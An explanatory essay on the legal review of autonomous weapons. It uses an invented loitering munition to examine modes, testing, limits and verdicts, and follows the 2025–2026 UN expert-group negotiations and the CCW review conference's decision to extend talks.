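The army has an incentive to describe a narrower use than it intends. If the statement mentions only desert, the munition's review is much easier, and nothing physically prevents the army from later sending it to a brigade in farming country. A reviewer can check the statement against the delivery plan and the training programme. If every unit on the delivery list is stationed among wheat fields, the statement about desert does not describe normal use.

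### Reviewing each mode and transition

Some rules concern the weapon itself. The reviewer checks whether a treaty bans its type of ammunition and whether it causes unnecessary suffering. The invented munition carries an ordinary explosive charge, so it passes both tests quickly. Deciding whether it is indiscriminate by nature takes much longer, because the answer can differ between modes.

Damian Copeland, a former Australian Army legal officer, proposes a method for reviewing autonomous weapons in *A Functional Approach to the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2024). A traditional review examines the weapon and leaves whoever fires it to follow the rules on attacks. Copeland argues that when software takes over a task those rules govern, such as identifying a target, the reviewer must also check whether the software can perform the task as the law requires.

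In the invented munition's remote mode, the operator identifies the target, so the reviewer asks much the same questions as for a guided missile, for example whether the video is good enough at dusk to tell a tank from a bulldozer. In lock-on mode, the software has to keep following the vehicle that the operator picked. In search mode, it has to recognise armoured vehicles, and the reviewer should also list the facts that an attacker is legally required to notice but the target profile leaves out. An armoured ambulance has the shape of a troop carrier, and only its markings and medical work make it a protected vehicle. A tank crew climbing out with their hands up are no longer lawful targets, but their tank still matches the target profile.

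The list shows which legal tasks nobody performs in a given mode. If the software can't recognise a surrender and no one is watching, the commander has to be satisfied before launch that a surrender is unlikely in the search area during the search. Otherwise, the munition shouldn't search there.

The same method works for transitions. For each row of the transition table, the reviewer asks which legal tasks pass between the operator and the software. If the link drops after the operator has identified a tank as the target, the software only has to follow it. If the link drops earlier, a neural network takes over the job of telling civilian vehicles from military ones, at a moment the enemy may have chosen. This second transition requires all the evidence that search mode requires, plus evidence of what the munition does in the first seconds after the change.

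### Reading the test evidence

Reviewers don't usually run the trials, and a lawyer may not know that 300 flights without a failure can include only 15 searches. Reviewers therefore need help from engineers who can say what a test record supports. The reviewers should find out whether the trials used the software version the army is buying, whether the results are broken down by mode, and how closely the test sites resemble the places named in the statement of normal use.

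Governments disagreed about that last point in September 2026. The GGE's December 2025 draft had recommended testing that included "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use. According to a transcript published by the United Nations, the chair dropped the word "realistic" because nobody agreed on what it meant, but Ireland wanted it back and objected that purely virtual simulations would not be enough. Brazil could accept the change but didn't want any wording that might allow states to test weapons in real operations. The ICRC suggested simulations that represent the expected operational environment as far as feasible.

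Speaking jointly that afternoon, Utrecht University and the Asia Pacific Institute for Law and Security pointed out another deletion. An earlier version had called for testing in "variable" environments. They warned that without the word, a state could test in a narrow range of conditions that don't reflect how it will use the weapon.

"Representative" is probably the most useful of these words to a reviewer, because a realistic simulation can still show the wrong country. The radar recognisers did badly in unfamiliar scenes, so a reviewer should approve a recogniser only for surroundings like those in which it was tested.

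Missing evidence should count against the mode that lacks it, even if the other modes have plenty. For example, the reviewer can approve remote mode but refuse search mode until the testers have made the weapon search enough times.

### Choosing a verdict

Under Article 36, the reviewer can reach one of three verdicts. The weapon may be unlawful in all circumstances, and then the army can't use it. It may be unlawful in some circumstances, which the reviewer then lists. Or it may be lawful within stated limits, and all other uses are forbidden.

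The last two verdicts differ in how they treat a situation the reviewer did not foresee. If the verdict is "not over towns", the crew are allowed to use the weapon at a refugee camp in open country, or may at least believe they are. A verdict of "only over the following kinds of terrain, with no civilians present" rules out the camp without mentioning camps. A list of forbidden uses works well enough for an ordinary gun, because the person firing can deal with unforeseen cases. With an opaque weapon there may be nobody to do that, so the reviewer should list the permitted uses instead.

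Whichever verdict the reviewer chooses, the crew has to be told the limits it sets. A restriction recorded only in a classified legal memo does not help a sergeant operating the weapon from a tablet. Ideally, the tablet would reject any search area outside the approved terrain.

### The American directive

The United States adds a policy review to the legal one. The Department of Defense set out this review in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and reissued in January 2023. Designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but a person does not necessarily have to approve each strike.

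The directive covers several questions that a reviewer would ask about the invented munition. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and area consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or request more input from the operator. A munition that enlarged its own search area without the commander's knowledge would fail this requirement.

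Three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons before formal development begins, and again before the armed forces field them. Exemptions include supervised weapons, such as the close-in gun, that defend crewed ships and bases against incoming attacks. Semi-autonomous weapons are also exempt, but only if they have no mode in which they are designed to work as autonomous weapons. The invented munition would therefore need the officials' approval because of its search mode, even if its crews hoped never to use that mode.

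The directive is stricter than most of what governments have agreed internationally, and it deals with modes directly. Its weaknesses are that "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, that a later administration can rewrite the whole directive, and that the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, though a legal review is still required.

### When a changed weapon needs a new review

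A verdict applies to the weapon that the reviewer examined. If the weapon has new software six months later, the verdict may no longer cover it.

The ICRC's 2006 guide to legal reviews covers weapons that a state modifies after they have passed review. The GGE's draft set of elements would have included a similar provision. In the version delegates discussed on 2 September 2026, states would review any further development or modification with a "substantial impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects.

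Pakistan supported the clause and said it mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Brazil made a similar point, noting that these systems keep developing. Russia wanted to delete the clause because, in its view, the ordinary legal review already covers such changes. The United States proposed deleting or narrowing it. Under the American wording, states should review a change to an approved weapon if it could make the weapon's use unlawful in all circumstances or substantially alter the circumstances in which its use is lawful.

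Russia's argument has some support in the ICRC guide. But the clause would do no harm even if everyone agreed that legal review already includes modifications, and not everyone agrees. In the same statement, the United States asked the group to insert "new" into the main paragraph on legal reviews, on the grounds that states review new weapons. With "new" inserted and the clause on modifications deleted, a government could argue that version 2 of an approved munition needs no review. Ukraine disagreed that the two provisions were essentially identical and wanted the text to keep the distinction between new systems and modified ones.

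The American wording is attractive because it directly addresses the purpose of a legal review. Brazil thought it might help the group avoid the long argument over what "substantial" means. But New Zealand's objection to the original clause still applies, because a state may have to carry out a review to learn whether a change has a substantial impact. If the developers of the invented munition retrain its network with 2,000 new pictures, nobody can tell from the pictures whether it will now confuse fuel tankers with troop carriers, so under either wording the person who decides that no review is necessary may be guessing.

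The United Arab Emirates wanted to keep the word "substantial" so that minor changes would not trigger automatic reviews. The concern is fair, because a manufacturer may issue dozens of updates a year. A state can address it with a two-stage review that relies on measured results rather than someone's impression of the change. After every change, engineers rerun a fixed set of tests and compare the old and new transition tables, which could take a day. Lawyers repeat the legal review only if there is a new mode or transition, or if an error rate has changed by more than an amount they set beforehand.

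American testers already had to do part of this under the 2012 directive. When software changed, they had to look for new operating states and for changes in the "state transition matrix", a more formal version of the munition's table. According to the Congressional Research Service, the current directive similarly requires a system to be tested again if its operating state changes, for example through machine learning. A variant needs a new senior review only if it differs substantially from the approved weapon, for instance in its algorithms, targets or operating environment.

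The mention of environment is important because a review can become outdated even if the weapon is not modified. If the army buys the hypothetical munition for use in the desert and then moves it to farmland, its code is the same but the original verdict can no longer be relied on. Neither the draft clause nor the American alternative covered this case, since both applied only when the weapon itself was changed.

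The United Kingdom preferred "material impact", which it said was more familiar to people who conduct legal reviews. New Zealand had also suggested "material", and a United Nations transcript shows that the chair's revised draft of 3 September adopted the word. It is less clear what happened to the clause after that. Another United Nations transcript records that on the evening of 4 September, Turkey referred to legal reviews in paragraph 37 and said each state would conduct them under its own obligations. In *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a United Nations transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, the chair's summary of the adopted report does not mention modifications, and Austria complains that important paragraphs had been deleted.

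The clause would not have created a duty for every state. Stop Killer Robots (2026) pointed out in March that Article 36 already requires reviews, and objected to the draft merely recommending them. For states outside the Protocol, reviews may be only a recommendation.

### Freezing the software before deployment

The simplest way to keep a verdict valid is to freeze the software, so that the army installs the same file that went through the trials and the legal review. Before each launch, the control station can compute the file's checksum, a short number that will almost certainly change if even one value in the file has changed. If the checksum doesn't match the one in the review, the munition is not launched.

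Freezing doesn't make the network less opaque, but it does mean that the test record describes the weapon that the crew is launching.

The network falls behind if the enemy changes its camouflage every month and a full review of each update takes six months. Medicine has a partial answer. The US Food and Drug Administration lets the maker of a medical device that uses AI submit a plan describing the changes it expects to make and how it will test each one. If the agency authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application.

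A reviewer could do the same for the invented munition by approving in advance any update that adds pictures of repainted armoured vehicles, does not change the target types or modes, and passes a test on several thousand civilian vehicles. The testers would need to keep finding new civilian pictures, because if they reuse the same set for every update, the developers will gradually choose networks that do well on those pictures in particular.

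Software that learns in flight is harder to approve, although this depends on what it learns. An autopilot that learns to adjust to ice on the wings raises no legal concern as long as the adjustment can't affect the target profile, the modes or the limits on the mission. If the recogniser learns in flight, the reviewer can't assess the finished weapon, because the recogniser can keep changing after the review.

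Utrecht University and its partner suggested two additions that would help after deployment. States would review modified weapons for "continued" compliance and keep records, such as operational logs, that let people reconstruct what a weapon did. A reviewer can make such logs a condition of approval and reopen the review after, say, the first ten searches.

### How each limit narrows what the user must foresee

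Limits reduce the number of possible strikes the user has to assess before launch. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), a joint report by SIPRI and the ICRC, groups these limits into controls on the weapon, controls on its environment, and human supervision.

**Target type.** In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC asks states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. It gives the example of a civilian bus that soldiers borrow for a day, which is a lawful target while it carries them but may be carrying schoolchildren again by the time the weapon strikes. A tank hardly ever changes status this way. The ICRC also wants a ban on weapons that are triggered by people's presence or whose target profile represents people, since a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds.

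This limit removes errors caused by an object changing status after launch. It does not stop the network from misclassifying a tractor as a tank. Even a network that recognised armoured vehicles perfectly could lead the weapon to attack an armoured ambulance, which is legally protected.

**Duration.** Suppose 50 civilian vehicles an hour pass through the invented munition's search area, and the network wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian vehicles. If the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags at least one of n different civilian vehicles is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The table gives this chance for several search times, both for this network and for the stricter recogniser with an error rate of 0.1 per cent. It assumes that no earlier strike ends the mission.

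| Search time | Civilian vehicles | Chance at 1% error rate | Chance at 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 5 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 30 minutes | 25 | 22% | 2.5% |
| 10 hours | 500 | 99% | 39% |

One munition can't fly for ten hours, but an army could reach that total by sending up 15 in turn for 40 minutes each. Although each crew would see only a short mission, the commander of the whole operation would almost certainly face at least one false flag. Someone therefore has to limit the total flight time across the operation as well as the length of each flight.

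The same calculation shows why a better battery can matter legally. If a new battery extends the munition's flight from 40 minutes to an hour, the chance of a false flag during a full flight rises from about 28 to about 40 per cent, even with the same software. The new battery arguably changes the weapon's anticipated effects substantially, but an engineer might not think to report it.

**Area.** A smaller search area usually contains fewer vehicles, but where its boundaries are matters more than its size. Suppose most of the 50 vehicles an hour use one road. If the commander moves the search area to exclude the road, and two vehicles an hour still cross the fields, the munition will encounter about one civilian vehicle in 30 minutes. The chance of a false flag falls from 22 to about 1 per cent, a bigger improvement than cutting the search to six minutes but keeping the road in the area.

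**Number of strikes.** A cap on strikes limits how often the weapon can repeat a mistake, though it doesn't make the first mistake less likely. Each invented munition can strike only once, but an army that launches ten together could still hit ten tractors, because all ten run the same network. If the crew launch one and wait for its last pictures before sending the next, they have a chance to stop after one tractor. IHLYI, an observer organisation at the GGE, asked in September for the draft to keep the number of engagements in its list of limits.

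The **absence of civilians** is the most powerful limit, because the recogniser then has no civilian vehicle to mistake for a target. It is also the hardest to guarantee for long. A car 25 kilometres away at launch, travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, could arrive in 25 minutes, before a 30-minute search ends. The commander needs to close the roads, have someone watch them, or limit the search to a few minutes after the last check for civilians. The guarantee is much easier to give at sea, with radar and no shipping lane nearby.

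**Locked modes.** When a mode is locked, the user no longer has to foresee what the weapon might do in that mode or how it might switch into it. If the army locks out search mode, the crew of the invented munition no longer need to consider what else might drive through the area after the link drops. The lock has to hold through a restart or a dead battery, and an impatient operator should not be able to bypass it. A menu setting that anyone can change is too weak, and a better design would need a key that only the brigade headquarters holds.

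**Supervision and deactivation.** A supervisor reduces what the user must foresee only if the link holds and the operator has enough time to act. The crew trials will have tested this. Otherwise the munition has to stop itself. A separate timer that disarms the charge after 30 minutes is about as predictable as a component can be. The charge should be live only while the timer keeps sending a signal, so that the munition is disarmed if the timer breaks. Disarming is usually better than self-destruction, since no one knows what the munition will be flying over when the time runs out.

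### Can limits rescue an opaque weapon?

These limits suggest an answer to the claim that opaque weapons cannot be used lawfully. The argument is that nobody needs to understand the neural network if simple, well-understood parts confine it to a place and time where it can do no unlawful harm.

The reply is right for some places, such as a stretch of desert where the only vehicles are enemy tanks. Even if the network chose among the tanks at random, it would harm no civilians. Its choices affect how well the weapon works but not whether the attack is lawful.

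Once a civilian vehicle enters the area, the network's choice of target matters legally. The attack is then lawful only if the network is likely enough to leave that vehicle alone, so the user must again ask how the network distinguishes it from a military target. Limits alone therefore make an opaque weapon lawful to use only to the extent that they make its choices legally unimportant. Where its choices still matter, limits reduce the number of possible mistakes, but the user also needs good evidence about the network.

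Limiting the weapon to an approved area also fails if the weapon can leave that area, for example because false navigation signals have misled it. A designer can reduce this risk by adding motion sensors that estimate the weapon's position without any outside signal, and disarming the charge when this estimate differs from the navigation system's position by more than, say, 200 metres. The approved area then needs an empty margin at least that wide.

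A sophisticated weapon would still be useful if armies could use it only where a simple one would do. Much naval and air defence happens in such places, and a munition that finds tanks in an empty desert without a radio link would be worth having. But a critic might say that armies will not pay for a weapon limited in this way, and there will be real pressure to relax the limit. The network is valued for its ability to pick out tanks among other things, so armies will want to use it in places that contain other things.

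Even in the empty desert, a tank crew might surrender during the search, or an armoured ambulance might join the column. An ordinary missile carries a similar risk during its flight, but the flight lasts seconds, while the munition may search for half an hour. The reviewer therefore has reason to keep searches short even where there are no civilians.

### The verdict on the invented munition

In this hypothetical case, the reviewer has the army's statement that the weapon will normally be used over farmland and villages with frequent jamming, and the developers have admitted that the network relies partly on churned soil.

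| Mode or change | Verdict | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Remote | Lawful within stated limits | Operator confirms each strike; search mode locked out |
| Lock-on | Lawful within stated limits | Pursuit of at most 30 seconds without video; no similar vehicles close to the target |
| Search | Unlawful over farmland and villages; lawful within limits elsewhere | Tested terrain, no civilians, closed roads, 30 minutes, one munition at a time |
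| Remote to search when the link drops | Locked out by default | Headquarters may unlock it if a search of the whole area would be lawful |
| Version that learns in flight | Refused | None |

Remote mode passes review because a person identifies the target and the munition does nothing until that person confirms. The operator can still make an unlawful decision, as anyone with a rifle can, but the fault would be in the attack, not the weapon. The approval depends on the lock, because without it a hill could switch the munition from remote mode to search mode, and the reviewer would in effect be approving both.

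Lock-on mode passes review because the software only has to follow a target that a person has already chosen, but it could switch to something else. If trials showed that it switched vehicles once in 200 pursuits on an open road but once in 12 in heavy traffic, the reviewer would have good reason to forbid lock-on near similar vehicles. The 30-second limit restricts how much the situation can change after the operator loses sight of it. At 40 metres a second, the munition covers 1.2 kilometres in that time. If it hasn't reached the target by then, it flies to a preset point and crashes. Someone has to choose that point as carefully as a target, since the munition may come down there with nobody watching.

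Search mode fails the review for the use the army proposed. Farmland contains tractors on churned soil, the combination that the network gets wrong, and the 1 per cent error rate is an average, so it is a poor guide to the rate in a field at harvest time. The munition could be far more likely to strike one of five working tractors than one of 25 cars on a road. The commander cannot direct it at tanks alone or estimate how many farmers it will kill, and either failing is enough to make the attack indiscriminate.

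Search mode can be lawful in an empty, closed-off area, where the network's mistakes would only waste munitions. That is enough to pass Schmitt and Thurnher's test, but the ICRC's test also requires the army to confine the mode to such areas in practice. The reviewer can satisfy both tests by approving search mode only for cleared areas and requiring a lock built into the weapon that headquarters opens for each mission.

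The reviewer does not approve the version that learns in flight, because the network that was tested may have changed within an hour of launch. The ICRC and Hua disagree about whether such a weapon could ever be lawful, but the reviewer can refuse this one without settling that question. Even Hua would require the manufacturer to show that the weapon would still comply with the law after changing itself, and the manufacturer has not done so. A frozen network with regular updates would also perform most of the same tasks.

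## Deciding between a new ban and existing law

The imaginary reviewer needed no treaty on autonomous weapons to reject the munition that learns in flight or to keep search mode away from farmland. Governments that think existing law is enough can point to results like this, but those that want a ban can reply that the results depended on the reviewer being careful and honest. Another army's reviewer might approve the same munition, and some armies have no reviewer.

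### The two options

The ICRC has urged governments since 2021 to agree on new binding rules. Its *Autonomous weapons* page recommends prohibiting unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to apply force against people, and strictly limiting all others. Under the 2021 recommendation, a weapon is unpredictable if people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects. Stop Killer Robots wants similar rules, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), but it would ban weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. Diplomats call this combination of bans and limits the two-tier approach.

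The ban on targeting people has little to do with opacity, since it could apply even to a completely predictable sentry gun. Deciding what to do about unpredictable weapons is harder.

The alternative to a ban is to apply existing law to each weapon and each attack. In September 2026 Russia said it saw no convincing arguments for additional restrictions or prohibitions, according to a United Nations transcript. It accepted that people must control these weapons but wanted each state to decide how. Reuters reports that Russia and the United States both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules. The American directive is detailed and fairly strict, but national rules like it bind only the country that wrote them.

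### What a ban could add

With a ban, developers could know early what they may build. Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend three years on a target recogniser that keeps learning in flight. Under existing law, its engineers can't know in advance whether the weapon will be lawful, because that depends on tests they can't run until they have built it and on legal reviews by each army that might buy it. One army may refuse the weapon, another may accept it for use at sea, and a third may never review it. If a treaty banned weapons that change their own target recognition after activation, the company would know before starting work that the weapon would be unlawful.

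Austria made a similar argument about governments in September, saying that states need legal clarity and that "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.

A treaty can also prohibit making, storing and selling weapons before a war, whereas IHL mostly regulates how armed forces use them. The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS included a clause under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with IHL, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures.

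Turkey wanted to delete the clause. According to a United Nations transcript, its delegate argued that IHL does not generally prohibit making or transferring weapons, and that only treaties written for that purpose do, such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. This is a reasonable objection to putting the clause in a non-binding report. If Turkey is right, it is also one of the better arguments for a treaty, because existing law then does little to stop a company from building a weapon that no one may lawfully use. According to Anews, the UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons that target people could spread to armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them.

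All of this depends on how states word the ban. If the treaty only required weapons to be "sufficiently predictable", the company with the learning recogniser would know no more than before.

### Why some governments prefer existing law

**A ban may repeat the law.** IHL already forbids indiscriminate weapons and indiscriminate attacks. The United States told the GGE that it could work with the ideas of anticipating and limiting a weapon's effects, but would not support a new prohibition on something already prohibited. Repeating a rule in slightly different words can do harm, because lawyers will then argue about what the difference means. The risk seems manageable, though. The CCW's 1996 protocol on mines repeats the ban on indiscriminate use specifically for mines, and no one concludes from this that armies may use other weapons indiscriminately.

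**Unpredictability is hard to define.** The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits laser weapons specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, so a lawyer can apply it by asking what the designers built the laser to do. Nobody designs a weapon to be unpredictable, and how predictable it is depends on where the army uses it. In the earlier example, about 2 per cent of the vehicles the munition's recogniser flagged in a quiet area were civilian, compared with 34 per cent in a busy one. A treaty that banned "unpredictable weapons" without specifying the circumstances would not settle which figure to judge the munition by.

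States could instead ban particular features, such as target recognition that learns after activation. Engineers can determine whether a weapon has such a feature. But a list of features covers only the dangers its drafters thought of, and nobody would have listed the scoring rule that sent five munitions into a combine harvester.

**Compliance with a new ban would be hard to check.** Suppose inspectors visit a depot, copy the software from 20 munitions and find that none of it learns in flight. The army could install a different version that evening, and the munitions would look the same. Inspectors can check a limit on missile numbers by counting the missiles, but to check this ban they would need continuing access to software that armies keep secret.

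However, the blinding laser protocol has no inspections either, and governments still thought it worth having. Compliance with existing law is also no easier to verify, because if outsiders can't tell whether a munition learns in flight, they can't tell whether its owner reviewed its legality honestly. The difficulty of verifying a ban is therefore a weak reason to prefer existing law, unless the ban would make honest states give up something valuable that states that cheat would keep.

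**Armies may need the weapons.** A state that obeyed a ban would lose the weapon's lawful uses. For example, a munition that learns in flight might adapt within hours to an enemy's new camouflage, and over an empty sea it might endanger no civilians. Existing law might allow that use, which a ban would prohibit. Russia claims that autonomous weapons have big advantages and can significantly reduce harm in war. Turkey supported measures against bias in these weapons but put on record that such measures should not discourage the development of AI models that can withstand jamming.

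This argument is strongest against a broad ban. An army that faces heavy jamming has good reason to want weapons that work without a radio link, but that isn't a reason to want weapons whose effects it can't predict. Commanders usually want to know what their weapons will hit. A narrow ban on learning after activation would still let the army update its software between missions, so the ban would delay adaptation only by the hours or days between updates.

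### The dispute over four words

The December 2025 draft prohibited the use of an autonomous weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also recommended that states ensure people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and expected effects. These provisions dealt with the same concern as the words "predictable", "reliable", "traceable" and "explainable", none of which appears in the draft.

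By 2 September 2026 the draft contained all four words, and Stop Killer Robots welcomed their return. Pakistan considered them conditions for human judgement and accountability. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, defended them on similar grounds. After Turkey said it was unsettled who bears criminal responsibility when a weapon selects a target by itself, he replied that this was why the text had introduced terms such as traceability.

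Russia objected that nobody had defined the terms. Its delegate said that Russia still did not understand exactly what they meant or how states would apply them in practice. Russia offered to work on definitions but would not accept a text that merely mentioned the terms. The United Arab Emirates supported appropriate levels of predictability and reliability, but also noted that neither had an agreed technical or legal definition.

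Nottingham University, an observer, proposed definitions the next day. They are in a United Nations transcript and come to roughly this:

- Traceability means recording and keeping a weapon's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that people can reconstruct them.
- Reliability is the probability that the weapon functions correctly and has the anticipated effects.
- Predictability means reliably anticipating what the weapon will do under foreseeable conditions.
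- Explainability means understanding its inputs, outputs, behaviour and performance under those conditions.

The first definition is useful as it stands because an engineer could turn it into a list of data to record. Testers could use the second to decide what to measure, but it doesn't set a minimum probability. The last is weak because the developers of the invented munition could meet it by describing the network's inputs, outputs and performance, without knowing that the network relies on churned soil. If explainability does not include the reasons for an output, it adds little to predictability.

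Turkey instead objected to the chair's removal of the word "adequate" from the clause. The chair had found the word ambiguous, but Turkey thought absolute predictability was unrealistic and wanted "adequate" or a similar word restored. In his revised draft of 3 September, the chair put "adequately" before "reliable". But he also moved "predictable" to later in the sentence, where "adequately" no longer applied to it, so Turkey asked again for a qualifier. Pakistan answered that it was not seeking absolute predictability and was open to qualifiers, which left little in dispute beyond where the adverb should go.

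In the revised draft, the chair removed the word "explainable". Chile, Peru and Austria regretted this, and Stop Killer Robots said it did not see the reason for the change.

Pakistan and the United States were further apart. The United States wanted every term tied to existing rules, such as distinction and proportionality, and said it would prefer to delete the whole clause. Israel agreed and objected especially to "traceable", saying it was unclear what standard the word set or how it related to IHL. Switzerland asked how a state could comply with IHL if it could not predict the effects of its weapons.

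Still, a compromise looked possible that afternoon. The United States said it was willing to work with the concepts if the text made clear that their purpose was compliance with IHL. Pakistan and Ireland were open to adding that link, and Ireland wanted to keep the concepts in some form so that later negotiators could take them up. A sentence stating that weapons should be predictable enough for their users to comply with the rules on attacks would have met most of the objections delegates had raised in public.

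### What the group adopted

The GGE adopted its report by consensus, officially on 4 September. The chair proposed to "stop the clock" that evening, and the meeting ended in the early hours of the 5th. According to Human Rights Watch, none of the four words is in the final text. It blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening widely supported provisions.

The table shows how the most relevant parts changed.

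| Version | The four words | Weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit | Understanding the weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | None | Use prohibited | States should ensure that people understand it |
| 2 September 2026 | All four | Use prohibited, but the US objects | States should ensure that people understand it |
| 3 September 2026 | All except "explainable" | Use prohibited, but the US still objects | States should ensure that people can understand it |
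| Adopted report | None, according to Human Rights Watch | Unclear | People can understand its use and effects, according to the chair |

It is unclear whether the prohibition in the third column survived. On 3 September the clause on mission parameters was in paragraph 37 and the one on legal reviews in paragraph 38. By the following evening, according to a United Nations transcript, Turkey was calling them paragraphs 36 and 37, while the description of autonomous weapons was still in paragraph 25. The drafters had evidently deleted a paragraph between paragraphs 25 and 37, or merged two. They could have removed this prohibition, which the United States had called duplicative, or one of the paragraphs on human judgement. Human Rights Watch says that the report restricts systems that cannot comply with the law, but that could also describe the general ban on indiscriminate weapons.

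The chair explained the small change in the last column on 3 September, in remarks recorded by the United Nations. It is difficult to ensure understanding, the chair said, so the text would instead ensure that a weapon "can be understood". That is fair to a government, which can't know what each soldier has understood. But the change matters because an army could now claim to have done enough by issuing a clear manual, even if its soldiers never read it.

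The chair also removed the clause on making and transferring weapons. He said that "shall" sounded too much like a treaty for some delegations, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Germany, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that regretted the deletion. Human Rights Watch says the final version also dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations and to international law other than IHL. The final version therefore contains less that applies to the company with the learning recogniser than the December draft did.

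These deletions do not change the law, because the report is not binding. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that the report creates no new obligations, and said the group's work should not be a step towards a binding instrument. The deletions matter more for later talks. On 3 September the word "predictable" was in the text, and its opponents needed everyone's agreement to remove it. A government that wants the word in a future treaty will now have to persuade everyone to add it.

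### The vote in October and the decision in November

Most CCW parties want a treaty. In September 2025, 42 states backed a joint statement at the GGE, which Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details* (2025) described as one of the highlights of the session. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). Human Rights Watch put the number at 76 in September, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties.

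Support was even broader in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee. In October, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by Anews. The number is so much higher partly because voting for such a resolution commits a government to much less than offering to negotiate on a particular text. The General Assembly also decides by majority, so no single government can block a resolution there, but the resolution doesn't oblige anyone to negotiate.

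The CCW's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots wanted it to allow one year to negotiate a protocol, as they explained in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). Seven states, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed negotiations. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that around 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Under the consensus rule, any one of the three could have blocked it.

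Early on 21 November the conference agreed that the expert group should spend two more years on an instrument. The conference's president said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so participants settled on "develop" (the word in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*; other reports use "elaborate"). The group may also recommend the instrument's legal form, which could be a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding instrument was still possible. She wanted work to begin as early as the following Monday, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

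The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. A Brazilian ambassador said that diplomats "are very slow," according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*.

The new mandate goes further than the last one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument. But the group still decides by consensus, so the governments that avoided the word "negotiate" can also block a binding protocol in 2028.

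Supporters could write a treaty outside the CCW, without these governments. Governments did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997, after the CCW had agreed only on restrictions. Most countries joined the mine ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025, several European states near Russia, including Finland and Poland, decided to leave it because they thought they might need mines. The countries that build most autonomous weapons might also stay out of a treaty banning them. The treaty could still influence companies and banks in the countries that joined, and its ban could be much clearer than one that Russia and the United States had to approve.

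### What each wording would do

Whichever route they take, the drafters will have to choose words, and the invented munition shows how much depends on their choice.

Suppose first that an army uses the munition over farmland in remote mode, with the change to search mode unlocked. The crew know the lost-link rule but cannot tell what the munition will hit if the link drops. The prohibition in the December draft would apply to this use, because the crew cannot anticipate and limit the effects, but not to use of the same munition in an empty desert. On the ICRC's reading, existing law also forbids the first use and allows the second, which supports the American complaint about duplication. But Israel argued in September that IHL does not require attackers to be able to anticipate a weapon's effects. As long as governments disagree about this, a treaty that settled the question would do more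 than repeat existing law.

If the crew have never heard of the lost-link rule, the December wording is less clear. Only the designers can anticipate the change, and the prohibition does not specify whose foresight counts, although one of the draft's recommended measures refers to those responsible for the weapon's use. A predictability requirement would need the same clarification. The adopted wording is the least helpful here, since a manufacturer could argue that the crew can understand the munition because its manual explains the rule.

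None of these versions mentions operating modes. For a weapon that changes mode, a specific rule would be more useful than any of the four disputed words. States could agree that a weapon must not enter a mode in which it selects targets unless its user has assessed and authorised that mode for the whole area the weapon can reach. An engineer could design a lock to meet this rule, and an investigator could check the logs afterwards.

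Now suppose the munition stays in search mode, but its network is frozen and opaque. The December prohibition concerns the effects of an attack, so the network's opacity matters only if it prevents the user from anticipating them. The prohibition would allow the munition in the empty desert but not over farmland. The draft of 3 September would have led to much the same result, but would also have recommended good records. A requirement of explainability, in its ordinary meaning, would have been stricter, because the developers would have needed to find out about the soil. The ICRC's 2021 wording also uses the word "explain", but about the weapon's effects. A user in the desert could perhaps satisfy it by explaining that every vehicle within reach is an enemy tank.

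The adopted report seems to set the weakest requirements for an opaque weapon. If the chair's summary is accurate, people must be able to understand how to use the weapon and what effects to expect, and an army could say that its test results give them that understanding. None of the four words would have specified how closely the test conditions must match those in the place of use.

The choice between a ban and existing law matters most for the version that learns in flight. Under case-by-case review, one reviewer might reject it while another accepts Hua's argument that a learning weapon could be predictable enough. The December prohibition would allow the same disagreement, because each side could claim to know whether the user can anticipate the effects. A treaty that prohibited target recognition from learning after activation would end the disagreement. It would also rule out a few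 uses that might have been lawful, but the trade-off seems worthwhile.
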